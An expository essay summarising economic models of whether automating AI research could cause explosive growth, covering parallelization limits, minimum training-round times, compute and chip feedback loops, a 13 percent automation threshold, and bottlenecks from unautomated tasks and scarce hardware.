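Training runs and experiments contain computations that must wait for the results of earlier ones. More computers allow more experiments to run side by side, but shortening each one takes better technology, such as faster chips. Trammell (2026) summarises a paper on this problem, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

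Researchers also have to coordinate, which slows progress. A low λ accounts for some of this slowdown, but with any λ above zero, enough researchers can still make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible, because no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes.

Trammell therefore sets a limit on the research effort that a field can use at any one time. The limit depends on what he calls parallelization technology, which is anything that helps researchers split up and recombine their work, such as Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents.

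If this technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the ceiling never matters and the usual model holds. If it improves more slowly than effort but faster than the software itself, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough for exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without causing growth to keep accelerating.

Once the ceiling limits effort, it replaces the efficiency function in the basic model. Software then doubles at a steady rate if the ceiling rises as A^(β/λ). The number of computers no longer affects the doubling time, because the laboratory already has more researchers than it can use.

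Past growth rates are weak evidence about this ceiling. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually limited progress more than the difficulty of coordinating them, so the estimates of r come from a period when the ceiling rarely mattered. In this model, an r below 1 would still rule out an explosion, but an r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one.

The height of the ceiling is unknown. Automated researchers could start with identical knowledge and share their notes instantly, so Trammell expects that switching from people to AI might give it a large one-time boost. He suggests estimating the ceiling by giving ever larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and finding the team size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

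*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes the stronger claim that adding more agents does not help produce new insights at all. AI could still speed up this work by thinking faster. A system that thought 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of such thinking in a few days.

However, faster thinking shortens only part of a round. If a 90-day round consists of 60 days of thinking followed by 30 days of training, thinking 100 times as fast cuts the round to 30.6 days. Thinking a million times as fast would save less than one more day, because training would still take 30 days.

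### How fast growth can be without a singularity

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time each round of improvement takes can get arbitrarily close to zero. He suggests that AI ability might instead grow exponentially at first, at a pace set by human researchers. As AI took over the research, rounds would get shorter and growth would speed up. Once rounds could get no shorter, growth would become exponential again, at a much faster rate, until ability approached some upper limit.

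In this account, steady doubling follows the acceleration without any new balance between opposing forces. But Ord assumes that each round improves AI by the same factor. With rounds of fixed length, the research equation gives a constant factor only if r is exactly 1. A minimum generation time prevents growth from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it does not by itself make growth steady.

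It also doesn't make growth slow. If each round takes three months, software still becomes about 290,000 times better in three years under Chan and colleagues' values. Ord gives a simpler example, in which AI speeds up research tenfold once and never again. The growth curve keeps its shape, but each year brings as much progress as ten years at the old pace, which would still be dangerous.

The singularity test can be a poor guide to speed, as two of Ord's examples show. Both start at a level of 1. In the first, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies the current level, A, by 2^A. This has no singularity, but after four rounds, which take 25 months, the level has 620 digits. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to the level. This has a singularity, but the level is only about 500 after a century, seven months before it reaches infinity.

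For the next few dozen doublings, then, the speed and size of each round matter more than whether the rounds could ever add up to infinity. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for the main training run and for later training by reinforcement learning. Companies can measure these times directly, whereas researchers have to infer β from decades of noisy data.

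## What changes when hardware can grow

In practice, companies keep buying computers. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues cite figures in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* showing that the total stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. Ord holds compute constant, which makes sense for modelling an explosion but not a stall. If r is below 1, software growth slows towards zero, so even modest hardware growth eventually exceeds it.

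### How growing compute rescues stalling software

In the basic model, with AI doing all of the research,

growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Suppose compute grows at a constant rate g_C and r is below 1. The new computers push the growth rate of software up by λ times g_C each year. The rising software level pulls it down by β−λ times software's own growth rate. The two effects balance when

growth rate of A = λ g_C / (β−λ)

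Software then doubles at a steady rate, and r no longer has to equal 1. The balance also corrects itself, as in Jones's model.

Dividing through by β turns the multiplier into r/(1−r), so r alone sets the number of software doublings per doubling of compute.

| r | Software doublings per doubling of compute | Software doubling time if compute doubles every 7 months | If compute doubles every 3 years |
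|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 16 months | 7 years |
| 0.5 | 1 | 7 months | 3 years |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 3 months | 15 months |
| 0.83 | 4.9 | 1.4 months | 7 months |
| 0.9 | 9 | 3 weeks | 4 months |

Software can take years to reach these rates. Suppose that λ is ½, that compute doubles every seven months, and that software starts at a fifth of its long-run growth rate. Software then takes more than two years to reach half of that rate and almost five years to reach four-fifths. If r is 0.9, software might well approach its physical limits first.

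The growth rate of the hardware stock now matters more than its size. A laboratory that always has twice as many computers as its rival eventually has the same software doubling time, although its software is better by a constant factor of 2^(λ/(β−λ)). To double its software faster in the long run, the laboratory has to expand its stock faster.

At r = 1, growing compute makes software growth accelerate. The growth rate of software is δC^λ, which rises exponentially, but the software level stays finite at every date. Above r = 1, software still reaches a singularity, and does so sooner than on fixed hardware.

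Growing compute also allows many more efficiency functions to produce steady doubling. If research per unit of compute rises as A^η, fixed hardware requires η to be exactly β/λ. With growing compute, any η below β/λ works, and the long-run rate is

growth rate of A = λ g_C / (β−λη)

If λ and β are equal, for example, software grows as fast as compute when η is 0, twice as fast when η is ½ and ten times as fast when η is 0.9. Software also settles into steady doubling when the function is not an exact power, as long as the percentage gain in research from 1 percent better software settles at a constant below β/λ. If the function levels off completely, software still doubles steadily, growing at a rate of λg_C/β. Software grows at the same rate if experiments limit research effort, because the limit rises with the compute available for experiments.

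All of this depends on compute continuing to grow. If the stock of compute doubled every seven months for ten years, it would grow more than 100,000-fold. Nobody could afford that unless chips became far better or the economy far larger, though AI could help with both.

### Software and chips that improve each other

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which progress in one research field speeds up research in others. Better software provides more automated researchers, some of whom design better chips, which run more researchers. The economists call this the technological feedback loop.

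A version with two fields and a fixed number of chips, N, shows how it works. Let H be hardware quality, the number of calculations a chip can do per second. AI labour is then

Z = N × H × A

AI can do a share f_S of the tasks in software research and f_H of those in hardware research, while a fixed number of people do the rest. Each field has its own λ and β:

growth rate of A = δ_S Z^(f_S λ_S) A^(−β_S)

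growth rate of H = δ_H Z^(f_H λ_H) H^(−β_H)

If AI can do 20 percent of the tasks in a field, a 1 percent rise in AI labour raises research effort there by 0.2 percent. So when AI labour doubles, effort in software research rises by f_S doublings, enough to support f_S r_S doublings of software. Hardware quality gains f_H r_H doublings in the same way. Since AI labour is the product of the two, growth becomes explosive if

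f_S r_S + f_H r_H > 1

and doubling is steady if the sum is exactly 1. Neither field has to pass the test alone.

*Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier version of the model and supplies numbers for an example. It lists an r of 0.825 for software, from the chess program Stockfish, and uses an r of 5 for hardware, from the history of Moore's law. An r of 5 means that chips improved by about five doublings each time research effort doubled.

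With these values, software research on its own stalls even if AI does all of it. But AI needs to do only 3.5 percent of hardware research for software and hardware together to double at a steady rate, and any more makes growth explosive. The next table assumes that λ is 1 in both fields, that AI labour starts growing at a rate that would double it in a year, and that software and hardware start growing in the proportions that the loop settles into.

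| Share of hardware research that AI can do | f_S r_S + f_H r_H | Change in doubling time, per doubling of AI labour | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | +2% | none |
| 3.5% | 1.00 | 0 | none |
| 5% | 1.08 | −0.9% | year 112 |
| 10% | 1.33 | −4% | year 26 |
| 20% | 1.83 | −9% | year 10 |
| 50% | 3.33 | −24% | year 3.6 |

In the first row, people still improve the chips. If the chips never got better, each doubling would take 16 percent longer than the last instead of 2 percent.

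Just above the threshold, an "explosion" can take more than a century. Davidson and colleagues say that in their full model, too, growth close to the threshold may take many decades to reach infinity.

The example also assumes that better chips replace the old ones immediately. In reality, a factory has to make the new chips, and building that factory can take years.

### Output that buys more computers

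The second loop in the 2026 model runs through the economy. AI labour helps produce goods and services, and people spend part of the extra output on more chips, which supply more AI labour. This loop can work even if nobody discovers anything.

Economies have always reinvested output, but with diminishing returns. In the 2025 calibration, doubling ordinary capital raises output by only 0.4 doublings, because the number of workers stays the same. AI weakens this limit by letting people buy labour as well as capital.

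Suppose AI can do a share f_Y of the tasks in production, and AI labour doubles. Once ordinary capital has caught up, output has risen by f_Y doublings. If people always spend the same fraction of output on chips, the number of chips also rises by f_Y doublings. Automating all production (f_Y = 1) would put this loop at the threshold, where growth is steady.

AI can also do a share f_G of general research, which makes the whole economy more productive. Ideas are much harder to find there, with an r of only 0.32, but higher productivity also leads to more investment, which raises the effect to about 0.5. Adding everything together gives the full condition:

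f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_Y + 0.5 f_G > 1

In a review of the economics of full automation, Trammell and Korinek also find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it alone. In the condition above, whether automating research is enough depends on the kind of research. General research contributes only 0.5 even when AI does all of it, whereas hardware research contributes 5.

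Cunningham and colleagues add another way for output to improve AI. A growing economy generates more data, which developers can use to train more capable systems.

### The 13 percent threshold

The 2025 calibration rounds the r of software to 1, which simplifies the condition to

f_S + 5f_H + f_Y + 0.5f_G > 1

If AI can do the same share of tasks everywhere, growth becomes explosive when that share passes 1/7.5, or about 13 percent. Davidson and colleagues report the same threshold in their 2026 column. The threshold would be 17 percent with only the technological loop between software and chips, and about two-thirds with only the feedback that works through output.

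Hardware research accounts for most of the result because automating a task there strengthens the feedback five times as much as automating a task in goods production. If the r of hardware were 1 instead of 5, the threshold would rise from 13 to 29 percent.

Below the threshold, growth settles at a steady rate that depends on population growth. The equations of the 2025 version imply that automating a share f of tasks everywhere multiplies this rate by

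(1 − f) / (1 − 7.5f)

Automating 4 percent of tasks raises the growth rate by about 37 percent. Automating 7 percent roughly doubles it, 10 percent multiplies it by 3.6, and 12 percent multiplies it by almost nine. Davidson and colleagues put the doubling point slightly higher, at 8 percent. An economy could therefore automate more than half the tasks needed to reach the threshold before its growth rate doubled.

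In their simulation, calibrated to recent AI progress, AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. With that much automation and the rounded values above, the left side of the condition is about 1.3. The singularity arrives much sooner than in the two-field example, where it took 112 years, partly because output now buys more chips and partly because AI labour has been growing much faster than one doubling a year. Training efficiency has been doubling about every eight months and the stock of compute every seven. If training efficiency is a fair measure of research per unit of compute, AI labour has been doubling in a little under four months.

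### When the remaining tasks hold everything back

A threshold of 13 percent seems very low for a change this large, and it depends on a generous assumption. The main model combines tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 1, so enough work on automated tasks can always make up for too little work on the others. If AI can do 13 percent of tasks and AI labour grows a thousandfold, effective labour rises 2.5-fold, and it would rise without limit if AI labour did.

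With a lower elasticity, the gain has a ceiling. At Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61, even unlimited AI labour on 13 percent of tasks would raise effective labour by only 43 percent. Near that ceiling, more AI labour would add almost nothing, so the feedback would fade. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening" and consider such bottlenecks an important feature of the economics of AI.

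They find that growth can still be explosive if AI learns new tasks fast enough to offset the dampening. This is similar to Tadepalli's condition on how fast the share of human-only research tasks has to shrink. Forecasters therefore need to measure how quickly the share of automated tasks is rising, because a fixed share, whether 13 or 50 percent, is no longer enough.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects bottlenecks to delay the large gains. Computers can invert matrices very fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. In Jones's view, faster economic growth requires AI to take over the vast majority of these bottleneck tasks. Both arguments allow for an eventual acceleration, so the disagreement is mostly about how soon AI could do the tasks that slow down the rest.

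### Better software in an economy short of machines

Bottlenecks can also come from a shortage of machines. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, start from the idea that producing anything requires physical action and instructions for carrying it out. They call everything that performs the action hardware, including computers, other machines and human muscles. Software is everything that supplies the instructions, including human thought. Output is

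Y = F(X, S)

where X is hardware and S is software, and neither can fully replace the other. A perfect recipe does not feed more people if there is only one oven.

In their calibration to the US economy from 1968 to 2019, the elasticity of substitution between hardware and software is 0.83. With hardware fixed at its average level for that period, their formula gives these results:

| Improvement in software | Rise in output |
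|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 15-fold |
| 1,000,000-fold | 41-fold |
| unlimited | 61-fold |

In Davidson and colleagues' model, by contrast, if AI did all the work in production, a millionfold improvement in software would raise output about 4,000-fold on the same hardware, and output would have no ceiling.

The ceiling's height is very uncertain. Growiec and colleagues chose the elasticity and other parameters to roughly match past growth, workers' share of income and the pay gap between mental and physical work. They did not estimate the elasticity directly. Economists usually put the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.6, and using that value here would lower the ceiling from 61-fold to 3.4-fold.

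A ceiling on economic output does not by itself limit software progress. If automated researchers need only computers and r is above 1, software can improve explosively on a fixed stock of computers while the economy levels off. The economy would have far better designs for everything, but too few machines to build and run them all. Conversely, if a shortage of compute for experiments stalls software research, the economy can still grow by building more factories and robots that use existing software.

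Growiec and colleagues include hardware in their equations for both research and output. In the research equation, fixed hardware limits how much new knowledge researchers can add each year, so the growth rate of knowledge eventually falls towards zero. But this assumption about research is separate from their account of production, so someone could accept that account and still use the basic model for AI software.

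### How reinvestment leads to steady growth

As software improves, output per unit of hardware approaches a maximum. If people invest a constant fraction of output in new machines, hardware and output eventually both grow at a constant rate. Growiec finds the same long-run result in *Industry 4.0?*, using a model that also lets old knowledge decay. Once AI can do every essential task in production and research, the accumulation of programmable hardware drives growth, and the contribution of further software research falls towards zero.

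Growing hardware supplies the extra compute that keeps software progress from stalling. Growiec and colleagues suggest that compute could keep growing by 20 to 30 percent a year, doubling every two to three years, compared with 2 to 3 percent annual growth for the world economy today. If compute doubled every three years and r were 0.83, the basic equation implies that software would double about every seven months. However, the 20 to 30 percent figure is a projection of Moore's law, while the growth rate in their model depends on how much output people reinvest and how much each machine can produce.

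The forecast also assumes that AI can eventually do every essential mental task. If it can't, human thought remains the bottleneck, and Growiec and colleagues expect growth to continue at roughly today's rate or slow down.

Growiec and colleagues disagree most sharply with Davidson and colleagues over how far hardware can improve. Growiec and colleagues count better chips as a larger amount of hardware and rule out unlimited gains in hardware's energy efficiency. Physics sets a minimum energy for computation, and they note that physical constraints have already slowed the shrinking of chips. They agree that unlimited efficiency gains would make growth explosive.

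The high returns to chip research in Davidson and colleagues' calibration come from decades when chips were far from these limits. If the r of hardware fell from 5 to zero, the automation threshold would rise from 13 to 40 percent. With the chess estimate of r, automating all software research and 5 percent of everything else would then give a total of 0.9, which is too low for an explosion. With the 2025 version's value of about 1.3 for other software, the total would be about 1.4, and growth would still be explosive.
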